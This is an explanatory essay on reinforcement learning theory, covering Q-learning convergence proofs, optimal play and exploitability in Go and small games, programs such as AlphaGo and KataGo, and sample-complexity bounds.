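# Do Reinforcement Learning's Optimality Guarantees Hold in Practice? Convergence Theorems, Go and Unbeatable Play

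## What are reinforcement learning, an optimal policy and a convergence theorem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. The program acts, receives rewards (numbers that measure how well it is doing) and shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method on robots, online advertising and language models, but its most famous results come from board games, above all Go, where programs trained this way have beaten top professionals since 2016.

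For some reinforcement learning algorithms, mathematicians have also proved that, under certain conditions, the program's estimates get closer and closer to the values for the best possible behaviour. Such a result is called a convergence theorem.

### States, actions and rewards

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is a choice available to the program in that state. In Go, the state is roughly the position on the board and an action is a move. The reward is usually +1 for winning and −1 for losing, so a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

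A reinforcement learning program tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, because a program that maximised only the next reward would never give anything up for a later gain. Researchers usually weight that sum by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if seventeen, which slightly favours the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In a game that is sure to end, γ can be 1.

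The value function gives the total reward to expect from each state under a given policy. A second version gives the expected total for each action in each state, which is more useful for choosing moves.

The standard mathematical model combining these parts is the Markov decision process. Its defining assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and possibly chance, not on how the program got there. Murphy points out that one can always meet this assumption by including the relevant history in the state.

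An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy, from every state. Any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one, and at least one that needs no randomness. There may be several, but they all share the same value function, $V^*$, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

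$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The best expected total from a state is the expected reward for the best action there plus the discounted best total expected from the next state. $V^*$ is the only function that satisfies the equation in every state, so we can find an optimal policy without comparing whole policies, by solving the equation and then taking the action that attains the maximum in each state.

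Murphy works through a toy example with a column of five squares. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, entering the top square gives 0, and either one ends the episode. The program can step up or down from each of the three squares in between. The best policy is to always step down. With γ = 0.9, stepping down is worth 1 from the square just above the goal, 0.9 from the next one up and 0.81 from the one above that.

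The Q-learning algorithm can find these numbers without knowing the layout in advance. It keeps one number for each square and direction, six in all, starting at zero. After every step in this toy case, it replaces the number for that step with the reward just received plus 0.9 times the highest number at the square it reached. (Normally, it moves the number only part of the way towards this value.) The first episode happens to end at the goal, and the number for stepping down from the lowest of the three squares becomes 1. The 0.9 appears one square higher during the second episode, and the 0.81 appears above that during the third. By the end of the fourth, all six numbers are correct and further play doesn't change them.

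Under the general convergence theorem, Q-learning's table approaches the true optimal values if the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often and corrects its numbers in suitably shrinking steps. The toy case finishes in four episodes because it is tiny and involves no chance. "Infinitely often" is a condition about a limit, and the theorem does not specify how long a real run will take to reach those values.

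### A table of values and a neural network

Those six numbers form a table, with a separate entry for every state and action. Such a table for Go would be too large for anyone to store, or for a program to visit every entry even once. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows about $10^{172}$ arrangements, not all of them legal. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is $10^{80}$ (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*).

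Function approximation gets around this problem by replacing the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Today the formula is nearly always a neural network. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, fed the board to their networks much like a small image. A policy network output a probability for each legal move, and a value network output a single number predicting who would win.

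Changing one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. In a network, every position shares the same adjustable numbers, so correcting the estimate for one position also shifts the estimates for many others. This sharing is the main reason to use a network, because it lets the program evaluate positions it has never encountered. But it also means that a correction that improves one estimate can make others worse.

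Silver's team had a related problem early on. When they trained the value network on complete human games, it largely memorised who had won. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on other games. They then trained it on 30 million generated positions, each from a different game, and the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The network now predicted the winner almost as accurately from new positions as from those it had trained on. Some error was unavoidable, since no one can be sure of the winner midway through a game between fallible players.

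### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone of their colour on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Black starts. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Adjacent stones of the same colour along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing chain captures the whole chain and removes it from the board. Most versions of the rules forbid players to fill the last liberty of their own chain, unless the same move captures opposing stones.

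A group enclosing two separate empty spaces, which players call eyes, is therefore safe. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, because filling either one alone is an illegal self-capture. Players call a group "alive" if it can no longer be captured and "dead" if it cannot escape capture.

Go restricts moves that recreate an earlier position. Some rule sets ban only the immediate recapture that would restore the previous position (the ko rule), while stricter ones ban recreating any earlier position in the game (superko). Without such a rule, two players could capture and recapture the same stone forever. Because legal moves depend on earlier positions as well as the stones on the board, the state in Go strictly speaking has to include some of the game's history.

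A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In the scoring system that most programs use, each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. Human players normally agree at this stage on which stones are dead and remove them. A computer needs rules that don't depend on agreement. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a compact set popular with programmers, a dead stone counts until it is captured. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained a program on these rules, except that players need not capture stones stranded inside provably safe territory.

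Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensating points, called komi. Komi is typically 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a draw. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones, in effect free moves, before White's first move. By tradition there are up to nine, roughly one for each rank of difference, so the handicap is a convenient measure of the gap in strength between two players.

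### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play (games against copies of itself). Before each move, it looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017 it won a match against the champion Ke Jie (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*).

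AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor, used no human games and started from random play, given only the rules. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, and it beat a world-champion program in each.

KataGo is an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero. Wu first trained it for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, while later versions took the equivalent of more than 15,000 processor-days to train. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go system at the time.

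### Existing, approaching and arriving

People who say these programs play optimally can mean that an optimal policy exists, that an algorithm approaches it in the limit, or that a particular trained program has reached it. These claims are often confused. Silver and colleagues distinguish between them in the AlphaGo article, which includes statements relevant to all three.

An optimal policy certainly exists for Go, because the game has an optimal value function, which gives the outcome of every position under perfect play by both sides. In principle, a computer could calculate this function by working backwards from finished games, choosing the best move on its own turn and assuming the most damaging reply on the opponent's. This is the two-player counterpart of the Bellman equation. Dean notes that tic-tac-toe and checkers have already been solved exactly. Go has not been solved, and its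 optimal policy remains unknown, because the tree of possible games, with around 250 choices at each of around 150 turns, has roughly $10^{360}$ nodes.

Other proofs concern what happens as computation goes on forever. Silver's team cite a result that the choices made by Monte Carlo tree search converge to optimal play as the number of simulated games grows without bound. The theorem described above for Q-learning with a table is another example.

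Whether a given program has reached an optimal policy is a separate question. The AlphaGo team wrote that they would ideally like to know the optimal value function, but in practice they estimated the value function of their own strongest policy. Dean explains that an ideal value function would score each position by the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, and there is no direct way to collect data on that. So the value network instead learned to predict how games would end when AlphaGo's self-play policy played against itself.

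AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, even when Crazy Stone started with four handicap stones. These results are overwhelming evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Crazy Stone, but they don't measure how far it was from perfect play, because none of its opponents played perfectly.

Liu and Wang (2026) are less careful in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, where they write that their Go program, which trains without search, "learns a Nash equilibrium policy" through self-play. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy is an optimal one. Taken literally, the phrase means that the program has learned an optimal policy. Plaat is more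 guarded about the mathematics, writing that a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, is "still future work".

Convergence theorems and programs' wins over champions lend appeal to the argument that a trained program cannot be beaten, because its algorithm converges to optimal play and optimal play cannot be beaten.

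## What would it mean for a Go player to be unbeatable?

The second half of that argument, that nobody can beat optimal play, is nearly true of Go. An optimal player always gets at least the game value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly from a given position. In some positions that result is a loss, so an optimal player can still lose from there.

### Won, drawn and lost positions

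The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo defined the value of a position in a 1913 paper on chess. He wanted a definition that didn't rely on "subjective-psychological notions" such as the perfect player. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and described the games it covers, which have two players with opposed interests, finitely many positions, no chance and no hidden information. In every position of such a game, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Forcing a win means having an answer to everything the opponent might do, so it doesn't matter how good the opponent is.

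Later writers often misstate this result. Schwalbe and Walker cite a claim from a 1996 history of game theory that the first player can always avoid losing, but Zermelo left open the possibility that Black can force a win from the start. Many writers also credit Zermelo with backward induction, which means working backwards from finished games, but he didn't use it. The earliest proof of that kind seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

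Zermelo was more interested in how long a win takes. He claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a player who reached the same position twice could have played the second-visit move on the first visit and saved the moves in between. Dénes König objected that the opponent might not reply the same way both times. László Kalmár resolved this objection in 1928–29 by proving that a player who can force a win can always do so without any position occurring twice. He also showed that the winning player can choose each move from the current position alone, which in reinforcement learning terms means that an optimal policy exists and needs neither memory nor randomness.

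Go fits this description too, provided the state includes the relevant history. Under superko, every game has to end because the players eventually run out of new arrangements of stones.

### Solving a small game

Backward induction is easy to see in a game with one heap of stones. Two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

With one or two stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three, the player must leave one or two, so the opponent wins. With four or five, the player can leave three and win. With six, the player must leave four or five, so the opponent can win.

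| Stones left | Stones after each legal move | Player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Won | Take 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | Won | Take 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | Lost | None |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | Won | Take 1 |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | Won | Take 2 |
| 6 | 5 or 4 | Lost | None |

The pattern continues, and a player who must move when the number of stones is a multiple of three loses against correct play. The winner leaves a multiple of three each time by taking two stones when the opponent takes one, and one when the opponent takes two.

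A position counts as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, this becomes

$$v(s) = \max_a \big[-v(s_a)\big]$$

where $v(s)$ is the value of position $s$ for the player to move and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the turn has passed to the opponent.

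For Go this calculation is far too large, so nobody knows the value of the empty 19-by-19 board. Zermelo noted that the value of the starting position in chess was unknown, and added that with an exact answer "chess would of course lose the character of a game at all".

### Matching perfect play is the most an opponent can do

Suppose one player, the perfect player, always chooses a move that keeps the game value. Such a move always exists, because the value of a position is what the best available move achieves. The opponent's moves cannot lower the value for the perfect player, since it is already based on the most damaging reply, but an opponent's mistake raises it. The value therefore never falls for the perfect player, and at the end of the game it equals the result.

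An opponent can therefore do no better than the game value, even with unlimited computing power or full knowledge of the perfect player's policy. In the heap game, the player who faces seven stones and leaves six can announce the whole method in advance and still win every time.

The argument relies on the game ending. In a game that allows endless repetition, a player could keep a forced win available with every move and still never win. Kalmár's result shows that a player can always avoid this, but choosing moves that preserve the position's value isn't enough to ensure it. The problem doesn't arise in Go under superko.

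The result a perfect player can guarantee depends on their colour. If the starting position is worth +1 to Black, it is worth −1 to White. Someone who plays two games perfectly, one as each colour and both with the same komi, gets at least +1 from one and at least −1 from the other, so their total is never below zero. Nobody can therefore beat a perfect Go player in a match made up of such pairs.

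### How a perfect player can lose

A perfect player can still lose a single game. Suppose that perfect play on the empty board leaves Black seven points ahead before komi. Black then wins by half a point if komi is 6.5 and loses by half a point if it is 7.5. A komi of exactly seven would make the game a draw, but the usual half point means that one colour starts in a losing position. A perfect player with that colour will lose to another perfect player, and also to a fallible one who makes no mistakes in that game.

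So a loss proves that the loser made a mistake only if the loser had a position worth more than a loss at some point in the game. For Go on the full board, we usually can't check whether the opening position was worth more than a loss. But if a program loses twice at the same komi, once with each colour, it must have made a mistake in at least one game, because it started one of them in a won position.

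Winning doesn't prove that the winner played perfectly, either. With a heap of four stones, for example, the player to move might wrongly take two. The opponent could then win by taking both remaining stones, but if the opponent takes only one, the first player takes the last stone and wins despite the earlier mistake. In a game without draws, a mistake always turns a won position into a lost one, so whoever makes the last mistake loses. A long winning record may therefore mean only that the opponents made the last mistake in each game.

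Perfect play is also not always the best way to beat a weak player. In a lost position, every move still loses against perfect play, so a perfect policy may choose any of them. Suppose the policy moves first from a heap of six against a beginner who always removes one stone. It can remove either one stone or two whenever it is losing and still count as perfect. If it removes one, the heap goes 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0 and the policy wins. If it removes two, the heap goes 6, 4, 3, 1, 0 and the beginner wins. Similarly, White almost certainly starts a Go handicap game in a lost position, and the definition of perfect play doesn't specify how to recover.

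In games with draws, an imperfect policy can do better than every perfect one against a fallible opponent. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A safe move guarantees a draw, while a trap loses against the right reply and wins against any other. Against an opponent who finds the right reply only 20% of the time, the trap is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The trap is still a mistake by the definition of perfect play, and a stronger opponent would punish it.

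Perfect play doesn't have to win by much either, since half a point is enough. Under Zermelo's stricter definition of correct play, the winning side must win as quickly as possible and the losing side must hold out for as long as it can. This rules out some moves that the looser definition allows, but the move that prolongs the game most isn't necessarily the one most likely to confuse a particular opponent.

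### Exploitability

Results against ordinary opponents are therefore a poor guide to whether a policy is beatable. Exploitability is a more direct measure, because it compares the game value with the result against the opponent best suited to beat the policy:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here $v$ is the game value for the player using policy $\pi$, and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is that player's average result against an opponent using policy $\sigma$. The minimum is over all opponent policies $\sigma$. Exploitability is never negative and is zero exactly when $\pi$ is optimal from the starting position.

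Suppose a policy for the heap game is perfect except that it takes two stones from a heap of four. Starting with seven stones, it correctly leaves six. If the opponent then takes one stone, the policy goes on to win. If the opponent takes two, four remain, the policy wrongly takes two, and the opponent wins by taking the last two. The game value is +1 and the policy's worst result is −1, so its exploitability is 2, the highest possible. Yet the policy wins every game against the beginner who always takes one stone, and 75% of games against an opponent who moves at random.

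If the starting heap is five, the same policy leaves three and never reaches a heap of four. Its exploitability from five is zero, because a flaw makes a policy exploitable only if some opponent can bring about the position where it occurs.

When a policy has no randomness and the game has no draws, exploitability is either zero or as large as possible. The policy repeats its moves whenever the opponent repeats theirs, so an opponent who has won once from a theoretically lost position can win every time by playing the same moves. With randomness, exploitability can fall in between. If the policy makes its blunder at four stones only 1% of the time, its worst average result is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and its exploitability is 0.02.

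In Go, we also don't know $v$, but averaging over both colours removes it, because the values for Black and White cancel. The exploitability is then the average result of the best possible opponent, and it lies between 0 and 1. An opponent that wins 90% of its games with each colour averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.8, whichever colour the komi favours.

Such a test can only give a lower bound, because a better opponent might exist. Once the policy is fixed, looking for that opponent is a one-agent reinforcement learning problem, with the policy's replies as part of the environment. But the problem is still on the scale of Go, and nobody can search all possible opponents. An opponent that wins proves the policy has a weakness, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it has none.

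### Why average accuracy is not enough

A program that nearly always finds a value-keeping move can still be far from unbeatable, because a long game gives it many chances to make a mistake. If it makes 150 moves, each with the same independent chance $p$ of keeping the value, its chance of playing the whole game without a mistake is $p^{150}$.

| Moves that keep the value | Chance of no mistake in 150 moves |
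|---|---|
| 99% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 86% |
| 99.993% | 99% |

Even with 99.9% accuracy per move, a player makes a mistake in about one game in seven. Reducing that to one game in a hundred requires an error rate of about one move in 15,000. A mistake loses the game only if the opponent takes advantage of it and doesn't make a losing mistake in return. A program with 99% accuracy plays only about 22% of its games without a mistake, but it can win far more than that against fallible opponents.

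The bigger problem is the assumption of independence. An average accuracy is an average over some collection of positions, and the opponent helps decide which positions come up. Among heaps of 1 to 1,000 stones, the flawed heap policy goes wrong only at the heap of four, so it is 99.9% accurate. Starting from 1,000 stones, it makes 333 moves up to and including the one at the heap of four. If its errors were independent, it would have a 72% chance of making all those moves without a mistake. But an opponent who knows about the flaw wins every time, by playing anything until six stones are left and then taking two.

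Starting from 999 stones, this opponent loses to perfect play whatever moves it makes, so it risks nothing by steering toward positions where the policy might be wrong. It has no other way to win. Most Go opponents don't know which positions a program might misplay, which helps explain how a program could have many flaws and still lose very few games.

### When information is hidden

In Go, a player loses only by making a mistake or by having the losing colour. When information is hidden or players move at the same time, even an optimal player can lose through bad luck. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, a player who always chooses rock loses to paper, so the optimal policy is to choose each option at random with equal probability. This policy has an average result of zero against every opponent, and it loses a third of its games on average. The value of such a game is an average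 result, which an optimal policy guarantees without guaranteeing the result of any one game. As in Go, the player can safely publish the policy, provided that the individual random choices stay secret.

Stratego, a much larger example, is a board wargame in which each player arranges an army whose ranks the opponent can't see, so a predictable arrangement would give too much away. In 2022 DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, built a Stratego program called DeepNash. DeepMind (2022) wrote that its play "converges to a Nash equilibrium" and was therefore very hard to exploit, and reported that it ranked in the top three among human experts on a large online platform. The inference is rather quick, because convergence describes a limit that a trained program may not have reached. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and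 Test-Time Search*, judged that the multimillion-dollar attempts before theirs had not reached the level of top humans.

Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played twenty games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won fifteen, drew four and lost one. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games, the program played a fixed strategy throughout. Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next, which the former world champion Vincent de Boer considered a large handicap for the program. It would not have handicapped an optimal policy, which would have had no weaknesses to find. The result is strong evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman, but the one loss doesn't show that it has a flaw, and twenty games give a human very little time to find one.

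Programs can lose much more often than that and still be superhuman. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, losing 28% of the games. An optimal policy would presumably have lost some of those games too, and we can't tell from the scores alone how many of the 85 losses came from mistakes.

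## What exactly do the convergence theorems prove?

The convergence theorem for Q-learning, the algorithm that solved the column of five squares, applies to a single program learning in an environment that never changes. An opponent can be part of that environment only if its policy stays fixed. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weaker than zero exploitability.

### The Q-learning theorem

Suppose the program takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Q-learning then changes one entry of its table:

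$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\Big]$$

The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that currently looks best in the next state. The step size α determines how far the entry moves towards the target. With α = 0.1 the entry moves a tenth of the way, and with α = 1 the target replaces the old number, as in the five-square example.

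Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its optimal value with probability 1. ("With probability 1" allows for freak sequences, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever.) They assumed finitely many states and actions, a table of values, a fixed environment, rewards within some fixed limit, and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. The step sizes must also satisfy

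$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the step size at the $i$-th trial of a given action in a given state.

This result is about the numbers in the table, but they also determine a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest entry in each state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the table's convergence to show that this policy becomes optimal in the limit. The policy becomes exactly optimal while the entries are still changing. If the true value of the best action in every state exceeds that of every worse action by at least 0.2, no worse action can have the highest entry once every entry is less than 0.1 from its true value. But the program can't detect when this happens, because it has no access to the true values.

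### What the conditions require

The theorem assumes a table, and Watkins and Dayan note that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other ways of storing the values.

In a fixed environment, the probabilities and average rewards stay the same throughout training. An opponent who learns or switches policy during training breaks this condition. Self-play also breaks it and needs separate theorems for two players.

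Watkins and Dayan argue that, when chance is involved, no method could guarantee an optimal policy without the condition of infinitely many trials. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2,000 once in a thousand trials and otherwise nothing, so that it averages 2. A program that stops trying the second action after a hundred trials has a 90% chance of never having received the 2,000. Any finite cut-off leaves some risk of missing it.

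The trials can come in any order, and the program can act at random throughout and still learn the values of the best behaviour. This works because the target uses the next action that looks best, whether or not the program takes it. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Tsitsiklis (1994) pointed out that the 1992 proof implicitly fixed the schedule of updates in advance. His own proof lets the program choose what to try next based on its experience, as practical programs do.

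The two conditions on step sizes prevent opposite failures. Suppose an action ends the task and always gives a reward of 1, and its entry starts at 0. With step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the entry rises to 0.25, 0.33 and 0.375 but never gets past 0.5. The steps add up to only about 0.64, too little to correct the starting guess. Now suppose the reward is +1 or −1, depending on a coin flip, and the step size stays at 0.1. The entry never settles, and typically differs from the true average of 0 by about 0.23. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on avoid both problems, because their sum grows without limit while the sum of their squares doesn't. Without noise, the condition on the squares is unnecessary and a constant step size works.

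Go easily meets the limit on rewards because its rewards are +1 and −1, and Tsitsiklis's proof requires only that rewards have finite variance. The discount factor can also be 1, provided that the task always ends.

### Why the estimates converge

Imagine first a program that knows all the probabilities and can replace the whole table at once with the expected targets:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q(s',b)$$

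This replacement, $T$, is called the Bellman operator, and the table of optimal values $Q^*$ is the only one it leaves unchanged. If every entry of $Q$ is within a distance $d$ of the correct value, then the highest entry in each state is also within $d$ of the correct highest value. Averaging over the possible next states cannot increase that error, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Therefore

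$$\max_{s,a} \big|(TQ)(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \gamma\, \max_{s,a} \big|Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\big|$$

An operation that shrinks distances like this is called a contraction. With γ = 0.9, a largest error of 1 falls to at most 0.9 after one round, at most 0.81 after two, and below 0.01 after 44.

A real Q-learning program runs without the transition probabilities and samples only one next state at a time. Its target is the expected target plus noise that averages to zero. Tsitsiklis proved that the contraction makes the estimates converge despite this noise, as did Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh at about the same time in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. They had to extend the existing theory of noisy iterative methods because standard results relied on other measures of distance, while the Bellman operator is only certain to shrink the largest single error.

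Tsitsiklis's argument proceeds in stages. Suppose that all errors stay below some bound from a certain time on. Each entry then drifts towards targets whose expected error is at most γ times that bound, and the averaged noise eventually becomes negligible. So from some later time on, all errors stay below a smaller bound, and the same reasoning applies again. Each stage ends eventually, but the proof puts no limit on how long it takes. (With γ = 1, the largest error might not shrink, but if every policy eventually ends the task, one can weight the states so that the largest weighted error does.)

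Watkins and Dayan's original proof instead uses an artificial card game. Each step of experience is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order, with the starting table at the bottom. To take an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin weighted by the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. Q-learning's table holds exactly the optimal values for this game, and the game becomes more like the real environment as the stack grows.

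This picture also explains why the step sizes must have an infinite sum. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) shows that the chance of a search going past all the matching cards added since a given time is at most $e^{-\Sigma}$, where Σ is the sum of those cards' step sizes. If Σ grows without limit, this chance falls to zero, so the older cards and the starting guesses stop mattering.

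### A computer-checked proof

Proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists several published errors, including a peer-reviewed convergence result that its authors later withdrew as wrong. Zhang gives the first proof of Q-learning's convergence in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. Earlier projects with similar software had verified methods that are given all the probabilities, and a general theorem about noisy iteration, but not Q-learning. The Lean proof is roughly 10,000 lines long, and about a tenth of them establish a single formula for an average that Zhang calls "straightforward for humans to conclude".

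The theorem proved in Lean is narrower than the classical one. It assumes that the discount factor is below 1 and that one fixed policy chooses all the actions. Under that policy, the program must be able to get from any state and action to any other, without settling into a regular cycle. The step size at time $t$ is $1/(t+2)^{\nu}$, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang describes the limit of 2/3 as an artefact of the proof technique, but expects that allowing the policy to change during learning would require major additions. The Lean proof therefore confirms the core of the classical theorem, but the extension to programs that explore based on experience still rests on Tsitsiklis's proof on paper.

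### The best reply to one opponent

There is little reason to doubt the theorem, then. The trouble is what "optimal" means when the environment contains an opponent.

In this example of the stone-taking game, the learner moves first from a heap of four against the beginner who always takes one stone. Q-learning treats the beginner's reply as part of the result of the learner's move, so the next state is the heap the learner faces on its next turn. From four stones, taking one therefore leads to a heap of two, and taking two leads to a heap of one. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and γ is 1.

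The table has five entries, all starting at 0. The theorem allows trials in any order, so suppose the learner tries all five moves once per round, beginning with the two available at four stones. The step size is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, and so on.

In the first round, both moves from four stones have a target of 0, because the entries for the next heaps are still 0. With two stones left, taking both wins, so the entry for that move goes halfway to +1, reaching 0.5. Taking one leaves the last stone for the beginner, so the entry for that move goes halfway to −1, reaching −0.5. With one stone left, taking it wins, and its entry becomes 0.5. In the second round, both moves from four stones have a target of 0.5, the best entry at the next heap. Their entries move a third of the way there, from 0 to 0.17.

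| Round | Four stones, take 1 | Four stones, take 2 | Two stones, take 1 | Two stones, take 2 | One stone, take 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The values of both moves from four stones converge to 1, meaning a certain win, which is correct because the learner can always beat this opponent after either move. Discounting wouldn't make the values differ, since both routes win on the learner's second turn. If the learner breaks the tie by taking two stones, its policy is optimal for the problem it was trained on.

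If the learner instead faces an opponent who takes two stones whenever two are left, it loses every time. The learner takes two from the heap of four, and the opponent takes the last two. Taking one stone would have left three, which is a losing position for any opponent. The learner's policy has an exploitability of 2, the maximum, and more training against the beginner can't fix this, even though every number in the learner's table is converging to the right value.

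The problem can be worse than a tie. In the earlier example of the trap and the safe draw, Q-learning's values against the fallible opponent converge to 0.6 for the trap and 0 for the safe move. The greedy policy therefore always sets the trap and loses every game to an opponent who knows the reply.

In theory, it helps a lot to train against an opponent who plays every legal move with some probability. If the learner starts from a won position, the optimal value is 1, and a policy reaches 1 only if it wins against every sequence of replies that could occur. Since this opponent could play any legal sequence, that policy is unbeatable from the starting position. In the stone game, against an opponent who takes one or two stones with equal probability, taking two from four is worth 0 and taking one is worth 1, so Q-learning learns to take one.

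But the difference in value between a good move and a bad one can be tiny. Suppose that refuting a bad move in Go takes ten exact replies in a row, each the only correct choice out of 250. A random opponent plays all ten about once in $10^{24}$ attempts. The bad move's true value is then only about $2 \times 10^{-24}$ below 1, and any feasible amount of training will almost certainly not reveal that the move is bad.

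### How much data is enough

Researchers have therefore also looked for guarantees that hold after a finite amount of data. Usually the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value is within ε of the optimum. Results of this kind are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and Steier (2026) surveys them in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*.

In the simplest setting, the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state at will, without having to get there first. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, showed that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

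$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \varepsilon^2}\, \log\frac{S A}{\delta}$$

The upper bound is for a method that estimates the probabilities from the samples and then solves the estimated problem. The lower bound applies to any method that fixes in advance how often to sample each action in each state.

The two bounds match "up to constant factors", but the constants leave a huge gap between them. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound shows that about 20 trillion samples are enough, while the lower bound shows that some problems of this size need at least about 145,000. The formulas are therefore a poor guide to how much data any one project needs, but both bounds grow in the same way. Halving ε requires four times the data, and ten times as many states require about twelve times as much.

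*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012) sets out the counting argument behind the dependence on the number of states. If the total number of samples is too small, many state–action pairs must have received too few. For each such pair, the learner can't reliably distinguish between two possible environments whose correct values differ. In these worst-case problems, samples from one pair don't help with another. Zurek and Chen proved their own bound because they found gaps in the proof of a related one from 2013.

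The number of episodes needed still grows with $S$ when a learner must explore, reaching each state by acting. Steier credits Zhang and colleagues with a rate of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for this case, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

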